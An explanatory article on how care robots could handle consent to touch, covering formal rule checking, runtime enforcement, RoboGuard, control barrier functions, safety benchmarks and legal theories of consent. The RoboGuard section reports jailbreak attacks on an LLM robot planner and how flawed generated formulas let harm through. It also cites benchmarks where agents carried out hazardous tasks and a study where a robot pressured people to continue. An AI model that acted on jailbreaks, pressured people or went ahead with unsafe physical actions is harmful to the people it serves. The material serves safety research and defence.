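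The other, more serious fault is that the original rule forbids the robot to call for help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The repaired rule limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a way to check whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. A permission rule for touch has the same problem with anyone who has fainted, and it would need the same check.

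Different programs found these faults. SLEEC-TK looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and for rules that another rule makes redundant. LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules together. It also looks for rules so strict that the robot cannot do its job, and for harms the robot could cause while obeying every rule, although someone has to list those harms first. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules. The checks found 40 faults, about one for every six rules. This is a strong argument for checking, since the writers were careful and had a description of the system in front of them.

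The original tool's reports were hard to read. For the ALMI conflict, it listed 15 measures, only three of which mattered. A revised version showed just those three, and all four people who tried it resolved faults faster than with the original.

Clashes between safety and autonomy may be common in care. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another, in which one rule blocks a message to a caregiver that a different rule requires. The touch rule would soon be part of such a clash too, because someone would surely add a rule that the robot must release the forearm within a second of the resident withdrawing consent. If she says "let go" as she trips, one rule requires the robot to hold her and the other requires it to release her. The checker finds this conflict only if an engineer has declared that the robot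 cannot hold and release her at the same time. De Sanctis and colleagues write such declarations as "invariants", for example that the robot must never have to open and close a door at once.

Software can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one ALMI example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The software found a sequence of events in which a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and five minutes passed before the call for help, when the limit was four. Watching the robot in a kitchen would reveal such a delay only by luck.

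### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A design that passes these checks can still go wrong in use, especially if a neural network chooses the actions. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore built SLEEC@run.time, a runtime enforcer that evaluates the rules continuously.

The system has three main parts. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the room is too warm", which the team defined as 26 °C or more. The enforcer passes these conditions to an executable model of the rules and gets back a list of obligations, such as "alert the nurse". An executor translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's task manager, which puts them ahead of the tasks already planned.

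The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes through a rehabilitation programme. The rules cover privacy during training, access to medical data, snacks outside mealtimes and similar matters. None mentions touch, although one requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently, which a robot with arms might do by putting a hand on the patient's shoulder. Four academics who had published on SLEEC reviewed the rules in interviews and suggested changes, so the review shows little about what patients or nurses would want.

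In one of the nine rules, the nesting of exceptions determines whether the robot alerts a nurse when a patient is in pain. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she would like to continue, and if she also has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The rule therefore doesn't alert a nurse if a patient is in pain but has done all her repetitions. De Sanctis and colleagues say that they chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and that the robot's main program should handle severe problems. A permission rule could not leave pain to the main program, because pain during a touch is often the reason for withdrawing permission.

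To test the enforcer, the team generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out which obligations should follow from each. The enforcer returned the expected result every time, which is good evidence that it applies its rules correctly. The test did not check whether a robot would recognise the conditions, because a test program supplied them in place of the robot's cameras and microphones.

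With the test program on a small wheeled robot and the enforcer on a nearby computer, the delay between a change in conditions and the resulting obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds, with a maximum of 104. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers about 4 centimetres in that average time, far less than it would cover between two checks by a language model. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and the rest was spent passing messages and preparing data. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only 15 milliseconds for a set of about 40 rules.

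The team also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics. The robot showed an exercise on its screen and, when the rule required it, asked the user how to proceed. The demonstration covered only one rule, and the prototype did not yet support time limits, so it could not have enforced "release her within one second".

A harder limitation for touch is that the robot must be in a stable state before the enforcer can safely change its behaviour. A robot showing an exercise can switch tasks at almost any moment, but one halfway through lifting someone's arm may not be able to, and that is when the person is most likely to tell it to stop. The enforcer also relies on the robot's own software to carry out physical actions. If that software ignores an obligation, De Sanctis and colleagues treat the robot as outside the region their method can correct.

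### Checking a language model's plans

Whoever writes SLEEC rules has to think of each situation beforehand, but a companion robot will enter homes that its makers have never seen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RoboGuard, in which a language model writes the detailed rules for each scene and conventional software enforces them.

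The designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules in plain English and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of regions, objects and people. A language model uses the rules and the map to write formulas in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. This model never receives the user's instructions, so those instructions cannot change the formulas it writes.

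The other stage, which contains no language model, converts the planner's proposed actions into a sequence of steps and checks it with an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts only sequences the formulas allow. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, whatever the planner proposes, this stage always produces a plan that is safe as the formulas define "safe".

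The researchers tested RoboGuard on a planner built on GPT-4o, with general rules about respecting privacy, not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, such as colliding with a person or knocking a shelf onto one, and ran all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment. Many of the prompts were jailbreaks, instructions worded to get around a language model's safety training. The strongest kind succeeded in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attackers could see RoboGuard's inner workings, they succeeded in 5.2% of cases. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 such prompts worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. The robot still completed every harmless task.

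These effects are large, but they concern deliberate abuse. When the researchers asked directly for harm, the unprotected planner complied only 1.3% of the time. A robot that mistakes "in a minute" for a yes is making a different kind of error, and none of the seven tasks depended on whether a person had agreed to anything.

Because the automaton does what the formulas require, RoboGuard's failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which the model had to recognise as a possible weapon as well as a tool. Letting the model reason step by step cut the success rate of attacks from 12.8% to 4.3% in one set of tests.

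Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, retested RoboGuard on longer instructions that mixed harmless and harmful steps. Every harmful plan that got through did so because the model had written an incorrect formula. In one case, the model was supposed to write a formula that prevented an oven from being left on, but it wrote one that forbade switching the oven off. Taheri and colleagues propose a rival system, so they had reason to look for weaknesses, but their diagnosis agrees with that of RoboGuard's designers.

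Permission would be easy to get wrong in this way. A model might translate "do not touch her until she agrees" as

¬touch W agreed

where W means "until". Once she has agreed a single time, this formula is satisfied for good, and the robot may go on touching her after she says stop. The safer version is

G(touch → agreed)

which requires her agreement at every moment of contact. Both are plausible translations of an ordinary English sentence, and Ravichandran and colleagues list conditions about time among those that RoboGuard sometimes missed. For a rule that rarely changes, such as one about consent, it would be better to have an engineer write the formula once and leave the model to work out which people and objects it applies to. One of the rules that Taheri and colleagues generate forbids touching a person while holding a knife. A robot can verify that by checking its own hand.

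### From the rule to the motors

A plan specifies that the robot will take her forearm, but not how fast its hand approaches or where the hand is after 200 milliseconds. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not be suitable when the robot's dynamics matter. A safety filter based on a control barrier function can fill this gap. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, cites a task-planning system that already includes one.

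The following example shows how one could carry a permission rule. Let d be the distance from the robot's hand to the person's body and m a margin that depends on permission, and define

h = d − m

The hand is in the safe region as long as h is not negative. The controller then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that sets how boldly the robot may approach. The closer the hand comes to the margin, the more slowly it has to move, and at the margin it has to stop.

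Suppose the margin without permission is 0.10 metres and α is 2 per second. If the robot's hand is 0.30 metres from the person, h is 0.20 metres and the hand may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. The controller leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged and cuts a command of 0.8 m/s to 0.4 m/s. If the person leans towards the hand at 0.2 m/s, the robot's limit falls to 0.2 m/s. When she agrees to be touched, the margin drops to zero.

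| Distance to the body (m) | Without permission, margin 0.10 m | With permission, margin 0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 0.30 | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s | Approach at up to 0.6 m/s |
| 0.20 | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s |
| 0.10 | Stop | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.05 | Retreat at 0.1 m/s or more | Approach at up to 0.1 m/s |
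| 0 (contact) | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or more | Stop |

This works even if the planner does not cooperate, as long as it cannot change the margin, which the enforcer sets from the permission on record. Contact limits still apply. At half a metre, the formula allows 1.0 m/s with permission, but a 15 kg arm that could hit someone's chest is limited to 0.54 m/s.

If the margin is exactly zero, the hand slows so much near the skin that in theory it never arrives, so an engineer would set the margin slightly below zero to allow light pressure. Each part of the body also needs its own margin, because permission to hold a forearm does not cover the waist. But a forearm resting in a lap is within 10 centimetres of the thigh, so the robot cannot reach the forearm and also keep its distance from the thigh. Somebody has to decide how far the other margins may shrink.

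Withdrawal of permission is the hardest case. Suppose the robot's hand is on the resident's arm, with a distance and a margin of zero, and she says "stop". The margin returns to 0.10 metres at once, so h drops to −0.10 although nobody has moved. The formula now requires dh/dt to be at least 0.2, so the hand must retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. If it keeps to the minimum speed, which falls as it moves away, it is 5 centimetres from her after about a third of a second, which is the right response for a hand resting on a shoulder.

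The same response is dangerous if she is leaning on the robot. The robot drags her by the arm if its fingers stay closed, and she may fall if they open. The formula includes a distance but does not account for her weight.

An engineer could raise the margin gradually. If it grows from zero to 0.10 metres over five seconds, the retreat starts at only 2 centimetres per second. Or the enforcer could first require the robot to lower her into a chair. Either way, the robot keeps touching a person who has told it to stop until it can safely let go. Someone has to decide beforehand how long this contact may last, and the robot needs another predicate, one that is true when she is relying on it for support.

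### The condition on every proof

Troquard and colleagues divide the statements in a SLEEC rule into facts that the robot senses and obligations that follow from them. The logic assumes that the facts are correct. RoboGuard's proof relies on the same assumption, and Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly wrong map of the surroundings would lead to unsafe behaviour. The barrier function likewise depends on a margin that another program sets.

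Some of these facts are matters of degree, and Assadi and Inverardi treat "dressed" as one of them. In their example, a user gives a T-shirt a score of 0.4 and trousers 0.5, and counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. The T-shirt and trousers pass, while one sock and a hat reach only 0.23. This is more accurate than a yes or no, and it lets each person set her own standard. But the program still compares the total with a threshold, because the curtains have to open or stay shut. A sleepy "mm" might score 0.6 for agreement, and someone would still have to choose the score at which a robot may take hold of a person.

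Only experiments with people, not a theorem, can show how often a robot correctly judges whether someone "has agreed". Suppose the resident nods to a neighbour across the room and the robot records that she has agreed. The robot will then take hold of her arm without her consent, even though its rules are free of conflicts, the enforcer returns the obligation that follows from them, and the hand slows down as the formula requires.

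## The view that a learned model should judge when touch is acceptable

A robot can follow its permission rule exactly and still act badly. Suppose a resident agreed this morning to let the robot wash her back. Halfway through, her son walks in, and she goes quiet and pulls up her towel. The permission on record still covers the person, body part and purpose, and she has not said no. A good carer would stop and ask. An engineer could add a rule about visitors, but it wouldn't cover a phone call or a neighbour shouting in the corridor.

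The alternative is to let a trained model judge each touch, in the hope that it will treat unfamiliar cases roughly as people would. Language models learn from text that describes people comforting, washing and embarrassing one another in more situations than any team of rule writers could cover. The LEGOS-SLEEC trial also showed that even careful rule writers make mistakes.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that household robot guardrails written in formal languages can block an explicit hazard but struggle when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops during the task. Blocking also leaves the task unfinished, so a robot that stops in the middle of a bath would leave the person wet in a cold room.

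Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied this approach to robots in general. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) deals with harms that depend on what is happening in a scene, not only on distances and forces. The researchers acknowledge that vision and language models hallucinate and that people can jailbreak them. But developers are already putting these models in control of robots that can touch people, so the researchers consider it urgent to improve the models' judgement.

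### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to judge proposed actions. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training chatbots with written principles. A companion robot's planner might propose the step "take her forearm". The judging model would receive that step, the rules and a picture or description of the scene, and the robot would drop the step if the model judged that the step broke a rule.

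A constitution leaves the model to apply the rules itself, whereas RoboGuard turns plain-English rules into formulas. A constitution's rules can therefore refer to things no sensor measures, such as whether someone is embarrassed, but nobody can prove what the model will decide.

An earlier DeepMind system, AutoRT, also had a constitution. According to OODA Loop, it consisted of safety prompts, including an instruction to avoid tasks involving humans. That instruction suits a robot that gathers training data in an office, but a companion robot has to distinguish welcome contact from unwelcome.

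Sermanet and colleagues generated their constitution automatically from real-world data rather than writing it by hand. They used text and image generators to produce undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also developed "auto-amending", which automatically adds nuance to rules.

In an invented example, an amendment might add an exception for falls to "Never take hold of a person who has not agreed". The amended rule would let the robot keep hold of a woman after catching her, so another amendment could add "and let go once she is steady". These additions serve the same purpose as "unless" clauses in a SLEEC rule. But a checker such as LEGOS-SLEEC cannot search ordinary English for conflicts, and each new exception to a permission rule gives the robot another reason to touch someone without asking, so a care home would want a person to review every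 amendment.

Sermanet and colleagues also explored a trade-off between specific and universal rules, using constitutions of different lengths. "Do not hold a seated person's wrist while she is drinking" is easy to apply but irrelevant to nearly everything else the robot does. "Respect people's bodies" always applies, but it is so general that the outcome depends on the model's own judgement. Specific rules therefore leave the same gaps as formal rules, and universal ones require the maker to trust the model more.

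Sermanet and colleagues include two rules on consent among their examples, so a constitution can at least express a permission rule. Researchers have to measure whether a model applies such rules as people would.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure how well models judge safety. They report that it contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Their main measure is the alignment rate, which is how often a model's judgement of an action matches people's.

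A model with a generated constitution reached the highest alignment rate, 84.3%. Models did worse with no constitution or with one written by people. This supports the case for learned judgement, since rules derived from many examples guided the model better than rules people wrote. But the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six. At that rate, a robot that decides 20 times a day whether to touch someone would make about three such errors daily, though the average doesn't show whether the model would do equally well on touch.

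Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, replaced this collection with a smaller and more carefully labelled one, ASIMOV-2.0. They based many of its scenarios on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has in his mouth a pill from his grandmother's case, and the proposed action is to tell her at once. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action would change the risk.

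Other items are videos five to ten seconds long, in which the model has to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. The remaining items are images paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and the model has to point only at objects that respect the limit. Five people labelled each text scenario and each video. The researchers published these results for models available in September 2025:

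| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Items | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury reports (text) | 319 | Identify the likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| | | Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| | | Judge the effect of an action on safety | 74% for the top models |
| | | Judge the severity of the risk after the action | 66% for the top models |
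| Videos | 287 | Find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Robot limits (images) | 164 | Point only at permitted objects | Limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it, and a companion robot needs that judgement. They also did worse on video than on text, although a robot sees a moving scene rather than a written summary. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot, generally scored lower than the larger ones.

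Training helped a good deal. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 extra pairs of images and limits, with worked reasoning that listed every object and marked whether it met the limit. After further training that penalised violations, the model broke fewer limits than any major model they tested. If touch is similar, a maker might considerably improve a robot's judgement with a few hundred well-labelled scenes. This is encouraging for this view, though judging whether a cup is too heavy is simpler than judging whether a hand on the shoulder is welcome.

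### Newer models and a newer benchmark

DeepMind has since released robotics models that are stronger by its own tests. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that the Gemini Robotics-ER models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% in text scenarios based on injury reports and by 10% in video ones. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) states that the next version, released in July 2026, outperforms ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

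That same month, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest benchmark in the series. It measures whether a planner like ER 2, which directs a separate vision-language-action model, refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is the closest of these to a permission rule, because a robot that is unsure whether someone has agreed ought to ask them.

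The published tests have little to do with consent. The robot limits in ASIMOV-2.0 fall into eight categories, such as payload, temperature and sterility, and none of them covers it. One example forbids the robot to touch anything hot from friction, but this is to protect the sensitive sensors in its gripper. In DeepMind's work on detecting people, ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. A companion robot, however, has to come close enough to take a person's arm.

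The way researchers label safety data would also work poorly for touch. Jindal and colleagues removed text scenarios on which their raters disagreed, because an ambiguous item has no reliable right answer. That makes sense for scenarios about swallowed pills, but with touch, disagreement is often the most important information, since some people like a hand on the shoulder and others hate it. A benchmark that kept only cases everyone agreed on would leave out many of the hardest decisions a companion robot has to make.

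### What an average score hides

An average counts all errors equally, but a robot that wrongly refrains from touching someone has usually done less harm than one that wrongly takes hold of them. In the ASIMOV-2.0 data, raters judged that 41 of the 319 proposed actions would make an injury more likely. A model that misjudged all 41 and got everything else right would score 87%, well above the 74% that the best models reached. Jindal and colleagues partly address this problem by scoring the recognition of severe risks separately. A touch benchmark would likewise need a separate score for how often a model wrongly permits touch.

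Robot policies that complete their tasks can have a similar weakness. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites SafeVLA-Bench, a test in which policies that succeeded at more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. In another set of simulated tasks, 38 to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety condition. A robot could likewise bring a resident to lunch on time every day yet frequently grip her too soon.

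A model may also recognise a problem and go ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews AGENTSAFE, a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks, on which even models that perceived scenes well refused almost nothing. In SafeAgentBench, agents rejected only 5 to 10% of 450 hazardous household tasks. These benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may refuse far more often. But the results are a reason to test what the robot does with its arm as well as what it answers when asked whether a touch is acceptable.

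### Learning what one person likes

A model trained on many people's judgements learns what most of them find acceptable, which may not suit the person in front of the robot. *PrioriTouch*, from Cornell University and Toyota Research Institute, describes a way to learn one person's preferences during care. The system starts with cautious settings based on a survey, then adjusts them to the person it is touching. The researchers favour learning during the task because people's stated preferences can differ from what feels comfortable once contact begins, and because comfort changes with posture, clothing and tiredness.

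The difficulty is that a robot giving a bed bath often touches several places at once. To wipe the far arm, it may have to reach across the person, so that its own arm rests on her belly and shoulder. PrioriTouch represents her preferences as a comfort limit for each part of the body. If f is the force on a part and f_max its limit, the controller tries to keep

J = max(0, f − f_max)

as small as possible for every part it touches, while keeping the hand on its planned path. Suppose the limits are 8 N for the belly and 12 N for the shoulder, and the robot is pressing with 10 N and 11 N. J is 2 N for the belly and zero for the shoulder. Lifting the robot's forearm would relieve the belly but might press its upper arm into the shoulder with 14 N. If the robot cannot satisfy both limits and still reach the far arm, it has to decide which goal comes first.

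PrioriTouch therefore learns a ranking of these goals. The controller satisfies the top goal, then uses the remaining freedom of movement for the next, and so on down the list, with less freedom left for each. For example, a robot arm can often move its elbow while its hand stays put, so it may be able to reduce the pressure on the belly without lifting the washcloth.

To choose the ranking, the system uses a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an option, observes how well it worked and updates its estimates. PrioriTouch extends a standard version that scores each option a as

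score = θ_a·z + α√(zᵀA_a⁻¹z)

Here z is a list of numbers describing the situation, including the force on each body part and the hand's distance from its path. The weights θ_a turn these numbers into an estimate of how well the option will work. The other term gives untried options a bonus, scaled by the constant α. It uses the matrix A_a, which records the system's experience with the option, and is large when the system has little experience of it in similar situations. PrioriTouch fills the ranking one place at a time, taking into account the goals it has already placed.

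Trying untested rankings on a person could hurt her, because reducing the force on one part of her body may increase it on another. The robot therefore tests them in a digital twin, a simulated copy of itself and the person. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", PrioriTouch records a request for a small decrease in force on her abdomen and updates the limit. The robot moves its arm back to a safe position, tests rankings in the simulation until it settles on one, and then resumes the bath.

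The researchers tested PrioriTouch in two simulated settings: spheres pressing on the robot's arm, and a bed bath. They also ran it on a real Kinova arm with touch sensors along its length. The arm had to reach targets in a maze of upright cylinders, each representing a part of the body with its own comfort limit. They compared PrioriTouch with a fixed ranking based on average preferences and a simple method that reorders the goals when a force exceeds its limit. Finally, they tried the system on people in a caregiving task. They report that it adapted to individual preferences without losing task performance or comfort. The cylinders let them test many contacts without risk to anyone, but couldn't be used to test how the system responds when a person no longer wants to take part.

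### Preference and permission

A preference about how to be touched is not permission to touch, and the researchers do not claim it is. PrioriTouch starts from a path that another program has already planned, so the decision to touch the person comes earlier. A maker who relied on the system alone to protect the person would face several problems.

PrioriTouch can represent feedback only about force. For any part of the body, the person can ask for a large or small increase or decrease, but she can't say "not there" or "stop washing me". A robot with no other way to receive feedback would have to treat "get off my stomach" as a request for less pressure.

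After she complains, the robot withdraws its arm, which is the right first response if she wants the touch to end. But it resumes once the simulation has produced a new ranking, and the published procedure includes no step in which the robot asks whether she wants to continue.

If a woman refuses touch on her belly, a maker might represent the refusal as a comfort limit of zero there. The robot would then count any force on her belly as a violation, but avoiding that violation would still be only one goal in a ranking. If reaching her far arm ranked higher, the robot would lean on her belly and record a poor score. A refusal should remove the option altogether, so it has to be enforced outside the ranking, by a program that can reject a path before the robot's arm moves.

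Relying on learned preferences can also lead a robot to touch someone without asking. If a resident has enjoyed a firm hold on her left forearm twenty times, a model trained on her reactions will predict that she will enjoy it again, and it will usually be right. But it may be wrong on a day when she is in pain or angry with everyone, so the prediction can't replace her answer.

### The reply that the model is one layer among several

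DeepMind does not present learned judgement as sufficient on its own. Parada describes "a multi-layered approach" that combines traditional physical safety measures with safeguards for AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* uses the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of protection has holes and a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through all the layers. The layers are semantic, physical and operational safety. The company also cautions in that document that its models' detection of people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits users from relying on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. Under those terms, a maker could not rely on ER 2 to decide when to take hold of a frail person.

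Force limits in the physical layer can catch some of a language model's worst mistakes, which answers the objection that the model is too unreliable to guard against injury. This answer works less well for consent, because the physical layer cannot catch an unwanted stroke on the cheek. Several layers protect a person only if at least two of them can detect the same error. For an unwanted gentle touch, the layer backing up the model would have to be something like the permission record and runtime enforcer.

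A maker could combine the two by letting the learned model veto a touch but never authorise one. The robot would then wash the resident's back only if the enforcer had her permission on record and the model did not veto it. If her son walks in, the permission on record still covers the washing, but the model can stop the hand and have the robot ask her again. If the model vetoes a touch needlessly, the resident has to answer an extra question, which is a minor inconvenience during a bath.

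The exception for falls would have to bypass the model, because there is no time for a question and hesitation alone could make the robot miss a falling resident. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 is off by 0.96 seconds on average when it locates the moment of a key event in a video. In that time, a resident who has tripped may already have reached the floor.

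## The view that consent cannot be reduced to a permission setting

An engineer who combines a permission record with a model that can block touch still treats consent as a fact that a robot can store and look up. Some lawyers and robotics researchers doubt that consent works this way. A resident may say yes because she is tired of being asked, or because nobody else will wash her, and the robot would store the same entry as it would if she had agreed gladly.

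In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Vasanth Sarathy, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University argue that consent includes tacit acceptance as well as explicit permission. One of their cases is a robot waiter clearing a table. Diners rarely tell a waiter to take their plate. They arrange their knife and fork a certain way, push the plate away or lean back as the waiter approaches, and they refuse by grabbing their fork. Some haven't thought about it, and only smile once the waiter has hold of the plate.

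A waiter clearing a plate makes the same movement whether or not the diner has finished, but what is good service after the meal ruins it if done too early. Sarathy and colleagues quote the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's remark that consent can turn "trespass into a dinner party, a battery into a boxing match". A hand on a resident's back can likewise be a help or an intrusion.

Another case is a robot that pushes someone out of the path of a car. People generally dislike robots approaching from behind, and pushing someone is normally wrong. But this person would surely have agreed to it if there had been time to ask.

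### Five kinds of consent

Sarathy and colleagues sort such cases by borrowing from tort law, which covers wrongs for which one person owes another damages. They use the law only as a guide to what people expect of each other, and don't suggest that robots should have legal status. The care examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind of consent | Meaning | Example in care |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A resident holds out her arm for the robot to take |
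| Apparent | She is not willing, but there is good reason to believe she is | She lets the robot put on a blood-pressure cuff, as most patients do, and hates it |
| Presumed | She has not agreed, but would if asked | The robot catches her as she trips |
| Constructive | She objects, but a reasonable person would agree | The robot briefly keeps her out of a room with broken glass on the floor |
| Reluctant | She goes along with it unwillingly | She turns her face away while the robot washes her |

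Actual consent is a state of mind, which the law distinguishes from the words or gestures that express it. A robot can record only the latter. If a resident nods while dreading the robot's touch, the robot has at best apparent consent, which Sarathy and colleagues say permits an act that remains morally wrong. Apparent consent also depends on what the other party knows. A nurse taking a new patient's blood pressure can assume he accepts being touched, but not if she knows he hates it. By the same reasoning, a robot's touch is harder to excuse if the robot has stored the resident's earlier reactions than if it arrived this morning.

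The formal touch rule, which lets the robot catch a falling person without permission, does not distinguish between presumed and constructive consent. For most people, presumed consent justifies that exception. But suppose a resident has told the robot never to grab her, even if she falls, because a carer's grip once injured her. Nobody can presume that she would agree. Only constructive consent could justify catching her, and Sarathy and colleagues call it controversial because it disregards the person's objections. The clause "unless personFalling" covers both situations, so an engineer who writes it has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a fall overrides a standing refusal.

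Even willing agreement does not always make contact permissible. In Massachusetts, consent is no defence to a charge of assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. Contact limits follow the same principle, since they apply with or without consent.

A yes-or-no setting also cannot record many ordinary answers. "Not yet" postpones the decision, and a diner who accepts more wine "only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec" sets a condition. What a person has agreed to often depends on the situation. When a head waiter approaches a guest and asks "May I?", a guest who holds out his arms has agreed to hand over his coat but not to a pat-down, even though neither of them mentioned a coat.

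Sarathy and colleagues don't conclude that robots should ask about everything. An elder-care robot that sought approval for every motor movement would be a burden. Asking can also offend, as when a hospital cleaner asks a patient for permission to throw out the get-well cards.

### When the robot's manner produces the yes

A person may say yes explicitly and unambiguously without having made a free choice. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots make this likely. These robots smile, follow people with their eyes and hesitate before reaching for something. They do this without feeling anything, but people react partly by instinct, and may keep doing so after someone has explained how the robot works.

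Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants doing a dull task knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. Some obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything new. In another study, people followed a robot the wrong way during an evacuation. Neither experiment involved touch, and Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often stage such studies to produce an exaggerated effect. The experiments show that a robot can pressure people, but not how often this would happen in a home.

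The paper's two main concerns are congruence and human autonomy. Congruence means that a robot's appearance matches its abilities, so the person understands what is really happening in the encounter. A robot can break this match by closing its eyes while it keeps watching through a camera elsewhere on its body. Similarly, a resident might see the robot pause attentively whenever she moves and believe that it will notice if it hurts her, although its sensors register only a hard push. If she agrees to let it wash her, her consent rests on a mistaken belief about what it can sense.

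Human autonomy means that the decision is the person's own. People tend to regard computers as impartial and to feel obliged to respond to someone who seems to be a companion, and a social robot can benefit from both tendencies. Its design can also limit a person's choices, as when a robot can hand over an object but cannot take it back. Berzuk and colleagues hold that a decision that was not the person's own is not consent, however much information the person had.

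This makes repeated requests risky. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* examined what a robot should do when a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal, though all groups agreed that her decision should prevail. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Encouragement seems harmless for a therapy session, but a friendly robot that asks a resident three times whether it may wash her could wear down her refusal. A formal rule could at least limit how often the robot asks.

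Berzuk and colleagues also put more responsibility on the company, arguing that if it uses a robot's charm to lower people's guard, it should be accountable for the risk it creates. Canadian law similarly expects bars to protect their customers, because bars profit from selling drinks that weaken people's judgement.

### One word with several legal meanings

The legal scholar Naomi Lintvedt questions whether consent is the right concept for robots at all. In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), she points out that the meaning of consent depends on the field of law and the jurisdiction. Her chapter appears in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, edited by Woodrow Barfield, Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo.

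Under European data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. In the American tort law that Sarathy and colleagues describe, consent is a person's inner willingness. They say contract law looks at outward conduct instead. Berzuk and colleagues, writing from Canada, stress that a contract needs a shared understanding of what the parties are agreeing to. So an owner who taps "I agree" while setting up a robot may have entered into a contract and allowed the company to process her data, but she hasn't agreed to the robot putting a hand on her waist later.

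Lintvedt finds that robotics researchers often confuse informational privacy, which concerns personal data, with physical privacy, which a robot can invade with its body. A consent screen might cover cameras, microphones and cloud storage in detail but never mention touch.

According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026), the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the dangers of people and robots sharing a space, but it does not require a robot to check that those people have agreed to what it does. The regulation applies from January 2027.

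### Whose agreement counts

In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt asked "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" She also quoted the legal philosopher Roger Brownsword, who warns against collecting consent "in a mechanical or a perfunctory manner".

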